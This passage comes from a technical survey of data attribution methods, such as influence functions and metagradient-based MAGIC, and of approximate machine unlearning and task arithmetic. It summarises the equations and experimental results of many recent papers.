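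Dai and colleagues removed a similar share of the data and saw clear effects. One possible reason for the difference is that they trained from scratch, whereas a model that can already decline questions may keep doing so without any particular fine-tuning example. They also used the same kind of sentence pairs for scoring and for the final test. Luo and colleagues scored examples by the likelihood of certain written answers but then counted how often the model declined, and one measure may change without the other.

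The success of rewriting is not evidence that the influence scores predict accurately. Each score predicts only the effect of changing the weight of an example with its original answer, and a new answer gives the example a different gradient. In this setting, the scores were useful for choosing which examples to edit but unreliable for predicting the effect of deleting them.

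## Differentiating through the whole training run

An influence estimate can differ from the result of retraining because the derivative is inaccurate or because the effect of removing data is not linear in the data weights. These causes are hard to tell apart with the usual estimates, because they rely on an approximate Hessian, damping and the assumption that training has reached a minimum.

Automatic differentiation avoids all three problems. It treats the whole training run as one function of the data weights and computes that function's exact derivative, the metagradient. If a prediction based on the metagradient fails, the cause must be nonlinearity or rounding error.

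This test also requires retraining to be repeatable. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) keep the initial weights and data order fixed, so the final model depends only on the data weights. They call this single-model attribution, which predicts how one particular run would have turned out without certain examples, rather than the average outcome over new runs.

### The chain rule over training steps

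Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, including the network's weights and any running averages that the optimizer keeps. Each step computes $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, where $w$ contains the data weights. After $T$ steps, a function $\phi$ measures something about the model, such as its loss on a test example. If $q_t$ is the derivative of that measurement with respect to $s_t$, the calculation runs backwards from the end of training:

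$$q_T=\nabla\phi(s_T),\qquad q_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top}q_{t+1},\qquad \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\Big)^{\top}q_{t+1}.$$

For plain gradient descent, the middle equation becomes $q_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,q_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $t$. Each time example $i$ appears in a batch, it adds $-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)^{\top}q_{t+1}$ to its score. This calculation never inverts a Hessian. If training on the full dataset converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian $H$, the repeated factors $I-\eta H$ form a geometric series that gives $H^{-1}$ and yields the classical influence formula.

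An exact derivative can still give a wrong prediction. The earlier model with a single parameter and two observations, 0 and 1, shows this when trained from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of ¼. After one step, $\theta=w_2/4$, which is linear in the second observation's weight, $w_2$, so the derivative correctly predicts that dropping this observation gives $\theta=0$. After two steps, $\theta=(7w_2-w_2^2)/16$, and the derivative predicts 1/16, though the correct value is still 0. At convergence it predicts ¼, and the correct value remains 0. The prediction gets worse because each new gradient depends on parameters that the data weights have already changed.

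The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, and storing all of them takes too much space for a large model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It divides the run into $k$ segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and reruns training within a segment to recover the states in between, dividing long segments again in the same way. With $k=32$, a run of 32,768 steps needs on the order of 100 saved states and about four passes through training. Each test example needs its own metagradient, which in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom.

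### Making training smooth

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and rarely useful. A small change in the training setup could change the derivative itself enormously. They measure this with three training runs. If $f(w)$ is the final measurement as a function of the data weights, $v$ is a direction and $h$ is a small step, the metasmoothness is

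$$\left|\frac{f(w+2hv)-2f(w+hv)+f(w)}{h^2}\right| .$$

This estimates the second derivative along $v$, so a lower value means smoother training, despite the name. If the value is high, methods that add up scores for individual examples are unlikely to predict the effect of removing those examples.

Adam is one source of the problem. It divides each update by the square root of $v_t$, a running average of squared gradients, and the derivative of $\sqrt{v_t}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v_t})$. When $v_t=10^{-12}$, the derivative is 500,000. Adding $10^{-6}$ inside the root limits the derivative to 500. Ilyas and Engstrom made this change for their language models.

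They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training are often enough to make the rest of the run smooth. The metagradient then starts from the resulting weights, so it leaves out the effect of the data used in those first steps. An exact derivative for a smoothed run may therefore be of little use for understanding the original training procedure or the effect of the earliest data.

### Removing more of the data

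Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on ResNet-9, a small convolutional network trained on 50,000 photographs; GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text; and Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 instructions and answers. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

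With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. TRAK, which linearizes the network around its final weights, and EK-FAC both reached only about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average over many runs and score higher when researchers average the retrained models over seeds. Even so, nonlinearity can't explain their low scores in these tests, because MAGIC's linear prediction, which used the correct derivative, was almost perfect.

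MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent. They attribute this to curvature in the data weights. For a removed set $S$, the second-order expansion is

$$f(\mathbf 1-\mathbf 1_S)\approx f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j\in S}C_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ gives every example full weight, $\mathbf 1_S$ has a 1 for each removed example and 0 elsewhere, $\beta_i$ is the metagradient score of example $i$, and $C_{ij}$ is the second derivative with respect to the weights of examples $i$ and $j$. Removing 500 of 50,000 photographs involves 500 terms $\beta_i$ and 250,000 terms $C_{ij}$. Removing 10,000 photographs multiplies the number of $\beta_i$ terms by 20 and the number of $C_{ij}$ terms by 400. The LDS falls only if the sum of the $C_{ij}$ terms differs enough between subsets to change their order.

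How quickly this matters depends on the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-9 for 2,000 steps and compared exact metagradients with 300 retrained models. Averaged over ten seeds, the LDS was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned for 256 steps, the LDS was above 0.99 for both fractions.

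Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for many test examples. Their method uses each backward pass to differentiate a weighted combination of test losses, then estimates the individual scores from a limited number of passes. For 500 test images, 100 passes gave an LDS of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for exact metagradients, which took 500 passes.

### Interactions between examples

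The $C_{ij}$ terms include the extra effect of removing similar examples together, which adding up separate scores misses. In a model trained to a minimum, let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ be the estimated weight change from removing example $i$. The second derivative with respect to two data weights is then

$$C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}H_\phi\,u_j+\nabla\phi^{\top}\frac{\partial^2\hat\theta}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j},$$

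where $H_\phi$ is the Hessian of the test measurement. The term with $H_\phi$ comes from the curvature of the test loss. The other term comes from the curvature of the path that the trained weights follow as the data weights change.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds the $H_\phi$ term to the usual influence estimate and leaves out the other term. When two examples change the weights in similar directions, this interaction term is usually positive, so the predicted test loss after removing both is higher than the sum of their scores implies. In logistic regression, the interaction between similar inputs is positive if they have the same label and negative if their labels differ.

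Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9. They removed groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch. The corrected estimates had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in every case, improving on ordinary influence by up to 0.67.

The missing term can still matter. In the model with observations 0 and 1, removing the second observation moves the parameter from ½ to 0, but ordinary influence predicts a move only to ¼. If the test observation is 1, half the squared error rises by 0.375. Ordinary influence predicts a rise of 0.125, and the correction increases this only to 0.156 because it uses the same wrong parameter change. If the test observation is 0, ordinary influence predicts the change in loss exactly, and the correction makes the prediction worse.

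Heo and colleagues also tried Basu, You and Feizi's correction for the curved path of the weights. This correction would help in the two-observation model, moving the predicted parameter from ¼ to ⅛. In their experiments, however, it was unstable, and adding it to the interaction term either changed the correlation little or lowered it substantially. They suggest that the path in non-convex models may not be smooth enough for a second-order expansion.

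The interaction term also helps with choosing data. Heo and colleagues selected 5 per cent of a pool of instruction data to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on seven tasks was 66.9 with the interaction term, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with ordinary influence. Ordinary influence selects the examples with the highest individual scores, and it probably did worse than random selection because many of those examples were redundant.

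These experiments used damped and approximate Hessians, so they don't show how much the correction would reduce MAGIC's decline at larger removals. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) computes higher-order derivatives of the training procedure in random directions. If training satisfies a condition that Gunn calls stability, the method can predict, to any desired accuracy, the result of deleting data, but halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation. Gunn has checked the condition only in a minimal set of experiments with a very small language model.

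### Optimizer, learning rate and remaining steps

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that follow the training run but approximate its derivative. They remove one example from a single step, repeat all the later steps, and compare the change in test loss with the prediction. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- Configuration errors come from a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure.
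- Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly the first-order expansion.
- System errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't give identical results each time. Deng and colleagues found these to be relatively small.

The largest configuration error came from the optimizer. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, even for models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Under AdamW, removing an example changes the weights and the running averages of the gradient and its square, and both averages affect later updates. Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, tracks all three changes together.

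For models trained with AdamW, AdamW-influence had a higher rank correlation with the true effects than the older formula in every setting. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, at a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.21. With plain gradient descent on the same network at the same rate, the older formula's correlation was 0.71 and AdamW-influence's was only 0.05, so the improvement came from matching the formula to the optimizer.

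The learning rate had a large effect on the remaining error. On the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation for AdamW-influence rose from 0.276 to 0.665 as the learning rate fell from $6\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$. Errors also built up over the training steps after the removal. Near the end of training, the method ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly, even at high learning rates.

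Fine-tuning GPT-2 for longer on more text had a similar effect. The table gives the rank correlations for AdamW-influence.

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.00005 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

At the highest rate, doubling the number of steps halved the correlation, but at the lowest rate it made almost no difference. The error in the estimated weight change, $e_t$, roughly follows

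$$e_{t+1}=(I-A_t)\,e_t-r_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the new error from linearizing step $t$, which grows with the learning rate, and $A_t$ is the learning rate times the curvature after Adam's rescaling. Old errors grow where the curvature is negative or above the stability limit, as in gradient descent on a quadratic.

Some of what Deng and colleagues count as linearization error may come from other approximations in their method, so their results isolate nonlinearity less cleanly than MAGIC's. Their method replaces the Hessian with an approximation built from individual gradients. For Llama, it also uses only 256 of the model's weights at a time and averages the results over ten such selections.

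### A full pretraining run

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch. It used the first open-source implementation of MAGIC, which Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues released with *Bergson* (2026), a library for data attribution. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic. The models had to solve 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training problems.

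Over the full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step back from the end. Over 30,518 steps, this multiplies it by between $1.004^{30{,}518}\approx10^{53}$ and $1.005^{30{,}518}\approx10^{66}$. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so a metagradient that starts at size 1 passes this limit after 18,000 to 22,000 steps. The first 27 to 42 per cent of the run would then have no finite scores. The observed shares of non-finite scores were close to this range, at 44.7 per cent in one run and 25.3 per cent in another.

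A number format with a larger range would not solve the problem. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, which implies that removing one block of 512 tokens would change the test loss by that amount, far more than any real change could be. The exact derivative may describe the effect of an extremely small change in a block's weight, but it is useless for predicting the effect of removing the block.

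Lee and colleagues then clipped the metagradient, shrinking it whenever it grew too large during the backward pass through training. This made every score finite, but the result was no longer the exact derivative. The LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a modest correlation. Increasing the constant inside Adam's square root didn't help either, because at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned to solve any of the problems.

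Differentiating through short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps and differentiated through only those steps. At the same growth rate, 100 steps would enlarge the metagradient by a factor of only about 1.5 to 1.6. With 1 per cent of the blocks removed, the median LDS was 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the fourth, at which the model had just begun to solve the test problems.

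Following training mattered even over these few steps. On six windows from the two model sizes, Lee and colleagues also compared gradients at the first checkpoint without following training. This gave an LDS of −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals.

In the 86-million-parameter model, windows with 256 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Windows with 512 blocks per step reached 0.97 to 0.99, but over only 25 steps. A window with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. Because step count and batch size varied together across the experiments, Lee and colleagues don't name either as the main cause. They did not run a 100-step window with 512 blocks per step, which would have helped separate the two effects at this model size.

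### Why the results differ

The table compares the tests by starting point and length. Except in the last row, the derivatives are exact and the removals cover 1 per cent of the data.

| Study | Model | Starting point | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 | Random weights | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92M | Pretrained | 256 | 0.995 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152M | Partly trained | 100 | 0.86–0.99 |
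| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86M | Partly trained | 400 | −0.08 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86M | Random weights | 30,518 | 0.17–0.22 (clipped) |

MAGIC's high scores are compatible with the failure over a full pretraining run. Ilyas and Engstrom trained their ResNet-9 for 600 steps, about a fiftieth the length of Lee and colleagues' full run. They started their language models from pretrained weights, which avoids the early phase of training, when the network's kernel changes fastest.

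The image classifier did far better over 2,000 steps than the language model did over 400, so length alone doesn't explain the table. The classifier was trained with a smooth activation function and plain gradient descent with momentum, and its learning rate fell to zero at the end. All of these may have limited how much a small early change grew. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning run had a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, a fortieth of the rate in Lee and colleagues' 152-million-parameter windows. Given Deng and colleagues' findings, the lower rate probably explains much of the fine-tuning run's higher score, but no one has computed exact metagradients while varying only the learning rate.

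Deng and colleagues' result for Llama is worse than we would expect from these tests. Their correlation was only 0.276 after 64 steps at a peak learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$, while Chen and colleagues reached 0.995 after 256 steps at nearly the same rate. The models, test data and type of removal all differ, but the comparison suggests that much of Deng and colleagues' error comes from their approximate Hessian and their use of only a small selection of weights, rather than from nonlinearity.

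### Single runs and repeated patterns

Even an accurate score may apply only to the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). A high score therefore shows that a block mattered at the point where the model saw it in one run, but it is weak evidence that the block would matter in another. Averaging scores over seeds could give a more general answer, but with correlations this low it would take many runs.

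Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Lee and colleagues wrote the arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, separate facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", explanations in words, and computer code. While the 152-million-parameter model was learning the skill, worked examples and separate facts were about two to three times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall. They were about as common among the most harmful 5 per cent. The same types stood out when other settings changed.

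Because both types appeared at both extremes, the scores do not show whether either was useful on balance. Lee and colleagues tested this by deleting each type in turn and training for eight passes through the remaining data. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. It solved 126 without separate facts, 139 without code and 144 without explanations. The four types rank in the same order among the most helpful blocks, although two rankings of four items would match by chance 1 time in 24. Worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so deleting them may have removed the model's practice with the format as well as with the arithmetic.

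## Testing approximate unlearning

Data attribution predicts how a model would change without some of its training data, and approximate unlearning tries to make that change to the model. The target is a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without the deleted data. Strictly, the target is a probability distribution over models, as in certified removal.

Nobody can check this condition directly in a network with millions of weights, so audits compare outputs. In a membership inference test, an attacker guesses from a model's output on an example whether the model trained on it. A model that answers at random passes this test, because it treats deleted and unseen examples alike. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) therefore compares unlearned models with retrained ones. For each example, it computes the margin, which measures how far the correct class's score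 exceeds the others, in 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. The KL divergence between the two distributions of margins is zero if unlearning is perfect on that example, and large if the unlearned model has stopped working.

Low loss on the retained data is not a sufficient target for unlearning. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that a large network may already fit this data perfectly before unlearning. The gradient of its loss on the retained data is then zero, so a method that follows that gradient doesn't change the model.

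Developers of language models often want to suppress certain outputs rather than approximate a retrained model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two goals and defines output suppression as making unwanted outputs unlikely while changing other outputs as little as possible. Suppression suits a developer who doesn't know which documents gave the model a dangerous skill, or who has found only some of the poisoned examples in a dataset. In the second case, even a perfect approximation of retraining without the examples found could leave the planted behaviour in place.

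### One update in a small network

In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Newton updates on a convolutional network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. The network has only 20,728 weights, so they could compute the full Hessian. They deleted one whole class and compared the results with retraining. An earlier version of the study, *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), also tested Golatkar and colleagues' method, which computes a one-shot deletion in a linearized copy of the network. The table gives average accuracies over three runs, in per cent. The last column gives the score of a membership inference attack, where 50 means chance.

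| Method | Deleted class | Retained data | Test data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 91.2 | 81.3 | 51.4 |
| No unlearning | 86.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 51.7 |
| Gradient descent on retained data | 84.7 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 51.7 |
| Linearized copy | 32.4 | 90.3 | 83.6 | – |
| Newton, damping 0.001 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 50.0 |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 1.4 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 50.4 |
| Newton, cubic penalty | 1.4 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 52.2 |
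| Cubic penalty, random batches | 0.1 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 52.0 |

The damped update and the one using a pseudo-inverse (which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues) destroyed the network. The damped update moved the weights by an average distance of 839 and the pseudo-inverse update by 3,709, compared with 0.36 for the update with a cubic penalty. Damping of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000 in a direction with no curvature, and by 10,000 in one with curvature −0.0009. The trained network had many eigenvalues near zero, so even a small gradient in those directions moved the weights far outside the region where the quadratic expansion holds.

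The cubic penalty adds a multiple of the cubed step length to the quadratic loss, which acts like damping that grows with the step. At the settings Bui and colleagues used, a step of length 0.36 corresponds to damping of about 0.9, or 900 times their default. So a local expansion of this network could produce a useful update, but only with far more damping than usual. The version with random batches, which recomputes the gradient and curvature 20 times, came even closer to retraining.

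These figures also show how little a membership attack can reveal. The attack scored 51.7 before any unlearning, so it could hardly detect training data even then, and it scored closest to chance on the two ruined networks.

Deleting a random 80 per cent of the images was an easy test for a different reason. The retrained network had learned from similar images, so it still classified 85.4 per cent of the deleted ones correctly, compared with 88.9 per cent for the original network. Leaving the original network unchanged tied with the best methods when measured by the divergence between predicted probabilities.

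The linearized copy removed part of the deleted class, but its accuracy on that class varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. In the test with random images, it changed almost nothing. These tests were demanding for the method because Golatkar and colleagues assume that outputs are linear around pretrained weights, but Bui and colleagues trained their small network from scratch.

A single update step can work well when the loss is convex. In *Delete and Retain*, Goel and Sridhar (2025) used one Hessian-based update to delete a class from a logistic regression document classifier, and accuracy on the other classes stayed close to that of a retrained model.

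Computing time is another obstacle in deep networks. Bui and colleagues' update with the full Hessian took 6,355 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the 61 seconds needed to retrain the network. The version with random batches took 36 seconds. For a language model fine-tuned on news articles, that version took 85 seconds, while retraining took 4,792.

### Does the error fall with the square of the deleted share?

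The squared-share bound that Kleiman and colleagues prove requires a unique, attainable minimum, as influence functions do. It also requires that the average Hessian have an inverse of bounded size throughout a convex region containing all the retrained models, and that the Hessian change only at a limited rate.

Deep networks generally fail these conditions. Bui and colleagues found many eigenvalues near zero in both their small network and Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and they also found negative eigenvalues in Llama-2. If retraining ends at a distant solution, the convex region has to include the straight line between the old and new weights, and the curvature may well be negative along that line. The derivatives of a ReLU network also have jumps, which break the limit on the rate of change.

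Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but the theorem still does not apply, because the result no longer estimates ordinary retraining. The constant in the bound may also be very large. If it grew as $1/\lambda^3$ with the damping $\lambda$, as it does with the penalty in regularized logistic regression, $\lambda=0.001$ would contribute a factor of a billion. When one example in 10,000 is deleted, the square of the deleted fraction is $10^{-8}$, and multiplying it by that factor would give 10.

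Kleiman and colleagues treat accuracy in a given application as something to test. They use influence only to find examples whose removal would barely affect the model, and leave those out of the unlearning procedure, which saved up to about half of the running time. For this purpose, influence estimates need to identify small effects, which is easier than computing the weights of a retrained model.

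### Many small steps

Other methods take a short step, compute new derivatives and repeat. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) choose each step to raise the loss on the deleted data by a set amount while raising the loss on the retained data as little as possible. They estimate both changes to first order. To justify these estimates, the paper considers one gradient step on one example and uses the familiar bound of $\eta\lambda/2$ on the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue. With $\eta=0.0001$ and eigenvalues below 200, the ratio is below 1 per cent.

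The result depends entirely on the learning rate and the eigenvalue. At a learning rate of 0.001 the limit is 10 per cent, and at 0.01 it is 100 per cent. Eigenvalues can also exceed 200. One of Cohen and colleagues' networks reached a peak sharpness of over 2,000, which would give 11 per cent even at the original learning rate. If training ended at the edge of stability, the ratio is the learning rate used for unlearning divided by the one used for training. Even when the average sharpness is below 200, the relevant eigenvalue can be higher, because the argument concerns the Hessian of a single example's loss, which can be sharper than the average.

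There is a more serious gap. The argument covers the effect of a step on the loss of the example that produced it, but unlearning also depends on how a step on retained data affects the deleted data. If $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients on retained and deleted data and $\varphi$ is the angle between them, the limit on the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|\,|\cos\varphi|},$$

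where $\lambda$ is now the largest curvature, in absolute value, of the loss on the deleted data. With gradients of equal length and $\cos\varphi=0.01$, a limit of 1 per cent becomes 100 per cent. Nearly perpendicular gradients are common in high dimensions, so the first-order estimate may be unreliable just where the two sets of data have little to do with each other.

The argument supports repeated short steps when the gradients are well aligned, because each step uses newly computed derivatives, but it does not support a single long update. Replacing 100 steps of 0.0001 with one step of 0.01 raises the limit from 1 to 100 per cent.

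For language models, McKinney and colleagues take a few larger steps and use curvature to protect other outputs. For a displacement $\Delta$, the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs on retained data is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on that data. The direction that raises the loss on the deleted data fastest for a given divergence is

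$$\Delta\propto(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,g_f ,$$

with damping $\lambda$. This is also the direction of the influence estimate for a linearized network. Suppression and approximate retraining therefore start in the same direction and differ in how far they go.

McKinney and colleagues approximate $G$ with K-FAC. On questions about fictitious authors, a single step brought the model closer to a retrained one than earlier methods did and preserved more of its other abilities. They note that the error from linearizing the network is typically unknown, and they offer no guarantee. This success is evidence that the step's direction was useful, but it doesn't establish that the linearized network would have predicted the new outputs.

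Some methods described as influence-based keep even less of the original formula. In *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reason that removing an example has the same first-order effect as adding one with the opposite gradient. Both effects contain the inverse Hessian, so it cancels when they are set equal. The method then trains on the added example with a plain gradient step, which amounts to gradient ascent on the deleted one. But the influence formula needs the inverse Hessian in the update itself. If the gradient has equal components in two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, the influence update moves the weights 100 times as far in the flatter direction, while gradient ascent moves them equally far in both. Liu and colleagues add corrections to stop the method from forgetting too much.

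*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence only to decide how strongly to apply gradient ascent to each deleted example. It computes influence for the last layer alone, because estimates for the whole network take a lot of computation and are often unstable. For the same amount of forgetting, this preserved on average 30 per cent more of the model's usefulness than treating all deleted examples equally. Such a method needs influence functions to rank examples sensibly, which they often do, but does not rely on the predicted size of any effect.

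### A wrong objective or a bad approximation

An unlearning method can fail even if it does exactly what its objective requires. Gradient ascent raises the loss on deleted examples, but it can raise it beyond the loss of a model retrained without them, which is also a failure. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. The right stopping point varies between examples, and some deleted examples should keep a low loss because similar ones remain in the training data. In Bui and colleagues' test with random images, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the deleted data to 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent for retraining. The 2024 version of the study reported 84.7 per cent for gradient ascent, presumably because of different settings.

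The damped Newton update failed for the opposite reason. Its objective, to lower the loss on retained data, was reasonable, but the approximation was so bad that accuracy on that data fell from 90 to 10 per cent.

The cause is less clear for gradient descent on the retained data, which slightly improved accuracy on that data but left the deleted class almost intact. The objective alone doesn't explain this, because the cubic methods minimized the same loss and removed the class. The network fitted only about 89 per cent of its training data, so there was still a gradient to follow, and the cubic methods could move further along directions of low curvature. If the network had already fitted all its training data, minimizing this loss would not have moved its parameters.

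### Predicting the outputs first

Georgiev and colleagues supply the missing targets by predicting what a retrained model would output:

1. They train models on many random subsets of the data and, for each input $x$, fit a linear regression of the output on which examples were present. The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ estimates the effect of including example $i$.
2. To delete a set $S$, they subtract its coefficients from the current output, which gives the target $f(x;\theta)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x)$.
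3. They fine-tune the current network to produce these targets on the deleted examples and a sample of the retained ones.

The earlier model with two weights shows why this can work where a step in weight space fails. Once the model fits $a+b=2$ and $a-b=2$ perfectly, the influence and Newton updates for deleting the second example are zero. Models retrained from zero weights on different subsets give $a-b=2$ if the second example is present and 0 if it is absent, and the regression recovers this exactly. Fine-tuning from $(2,0)$ towards $a+b=2$ and $a-b=0$ ends at $(1,1)$, the same weights as retraining.

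The method assumes that outputs are nearly linear in the data weights over the changes in question. It does not assume that the network is linear in its own weights or that the loss is quadratic, because ordinary gradient descent finds the new network weights and stops when the outputs match.

The fine-tuning data needs to include the deleted examples. Georgiev and colleagues showed this in a regression with 400 dimensions, 100 examples and 5 deletions. The space spanned by the retained examples contained less than 0.01 per cent of the weight change that retraining would make, so matching outputs on those examples alone made almost no progress. A Newton step would have solved this problem exactly because its loss is quadratic.

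Fine-tuning image classifiers on the true outputs of retrained models gave results close to those of full retraining, with less than 5 per cent of the compute. Partial retraining needed more than 60 per cent to do as well on the deleted examples. Fine-tuning on predicted outputs worked nearly as well as using the true ones. Earlier methods often produced models that were further from the retrained model than the original was. The largest remaining errors were on retained data, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting.

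These figures leave out the compute for the regressions, which used between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, though one set of regressions can serve many deletion requests. Replacing the regressions with TRAK's linearized estimates reduced this compute a thousandfold. The results were worse but still better than those of earlier methods. An inaccurate linearization probably does less harm here because it only shifts the targets, while in a Newton update it can move the weights very far.

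For random deletions, the effect of each example on its own output was enough to set the targets, but for sets of related examples, the predictions also had to include the effects of deleted examples on one another. The method remains hard to apply to language models, which have thousands of possible outputs at every position.

### One deletion after another

Real deletion requests arrive over time, and errors from each update can carry over into the next. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, then deleted 400 of them in five rounds. The table gives the results after the last round. The first three columns show the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, from 0 to 1. SCRUB is an earlier method that trains a network to match the original network on retained data and differ from it on deleted data.

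| Method | Deleted | Retained | Test | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 87.8 |
| No unlearning | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 100.0 |
| Cubic penalty, random batches | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 99.9 |

On the deleted questions, the cubic method closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the original and retrained models, but its answers on retained questions were worse than either model's. The membership attack still identified the deleted examples almost perfectly, probably because some trace of them remained. Bui and colleagues attribute the result to differences between the deleted questions and the test questions, but those differences also affect the retrained model, on which the attack scored only 87.8.

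The same method did better on an image classifier with 11 million parameters. After five rounds that together deleted one class, accuracy on that class was 2.3 per cent, and accuracy on retained data was within a percentage point of a retrained model's. In the 2024 version of the study, accuracy on the deleted class was 17.0 per cent for the same network and number of rounds, so the result seems to depend on the settings.

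Because this method computes new derivatives many times in each round, its results don't show that one-shot updates can safely be applied one after another. Bui and colleagues could not run the one-shot methods on the larger models. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, and expect their regressions would need updating after too many deletions.

Further training can also undo unlearning. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned language models on other data, the suppressed outputs became more likely again. Adding the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights often suppressed those outputs again, and worked better than reusing updates from other methods. The update was computed before fine-tuning changed the weights, so its effect must have stayed roughly the same despite that change.

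## Adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates

A task vector is the difference between a model's fine-tuned and pretrained weights, $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0$ for task $t$. Task arithmetic treats these differences as reusable parts. Adding several of them to the pretrained weights should give one model that can do all the tasks:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\sum_t\tau_t .$$

Developers usually choose the scaling coefficient $\alpha$ by trying several values on held-out examples. Subtracting a vector, which gives $\theta_0-\alpha\tau_t$, should remove an ability. Neither adding nor subtracting a vector needs further training. Extrapolating from the start of an RLVR run means adding one task vector with $\alpha$ above 1.

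In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which adds fine-tuning updates to a model's weights or subtracts them. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, early results showed that this changed the model's accuracy on each dataset largely independently of the others. The method worked on image models and on the language models GPT-2 and T5, and was most effective after fine-tuning with small learning rates and few steps. The usual explanation was that fine-tuning is nearly linear.

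### Exact addition and interference

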